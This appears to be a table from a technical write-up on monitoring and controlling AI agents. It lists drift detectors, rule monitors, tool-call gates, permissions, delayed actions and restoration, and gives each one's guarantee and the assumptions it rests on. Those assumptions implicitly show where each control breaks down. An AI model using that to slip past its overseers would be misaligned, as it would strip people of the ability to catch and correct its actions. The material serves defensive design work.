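| Text-distance detector | An alarm when messages differ from approved ones by more than a threshold | Harmful drift changes the messages more than harmless variation does |
| Timed test | A mean detection delay of T(1/p − 1/2) turns | Each test has the same chance p of catching the drift, and misses are independent |
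| Rule monitor that reads the action log | An alarm after any violation of a listed rule | The log is complete and the rule is correct |
| Anytime-valid alarm | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | The rate of false flags never exceeds the assumed rate, given everything before |
| Pinned rule | The rule's text is present at every model call | The scaffold assembles every context, and the rule fits |
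| State held outside the model | Compaction can't alter the record, and the agent can't skip a stage | Only the state machine can change the record |
| Gate before each tool call | No action that breaks a listed rule takes effect | Every action passes through the gate, its inputs are correct, and the agent can't change it |
| Permissions and budgets | The agent can't use other tools or spend more than the limit, apart from the excess of one model call | No other route to the tools exists, and model calls run one at a time |
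| Delayed action | Staff can cancel an error before it takes effect | Detection and review take less time than the delay |
| Scheduled restoration | An unwanted change to a restored part lasts no longer than the interval | The copy is sound, and the cause does not return |
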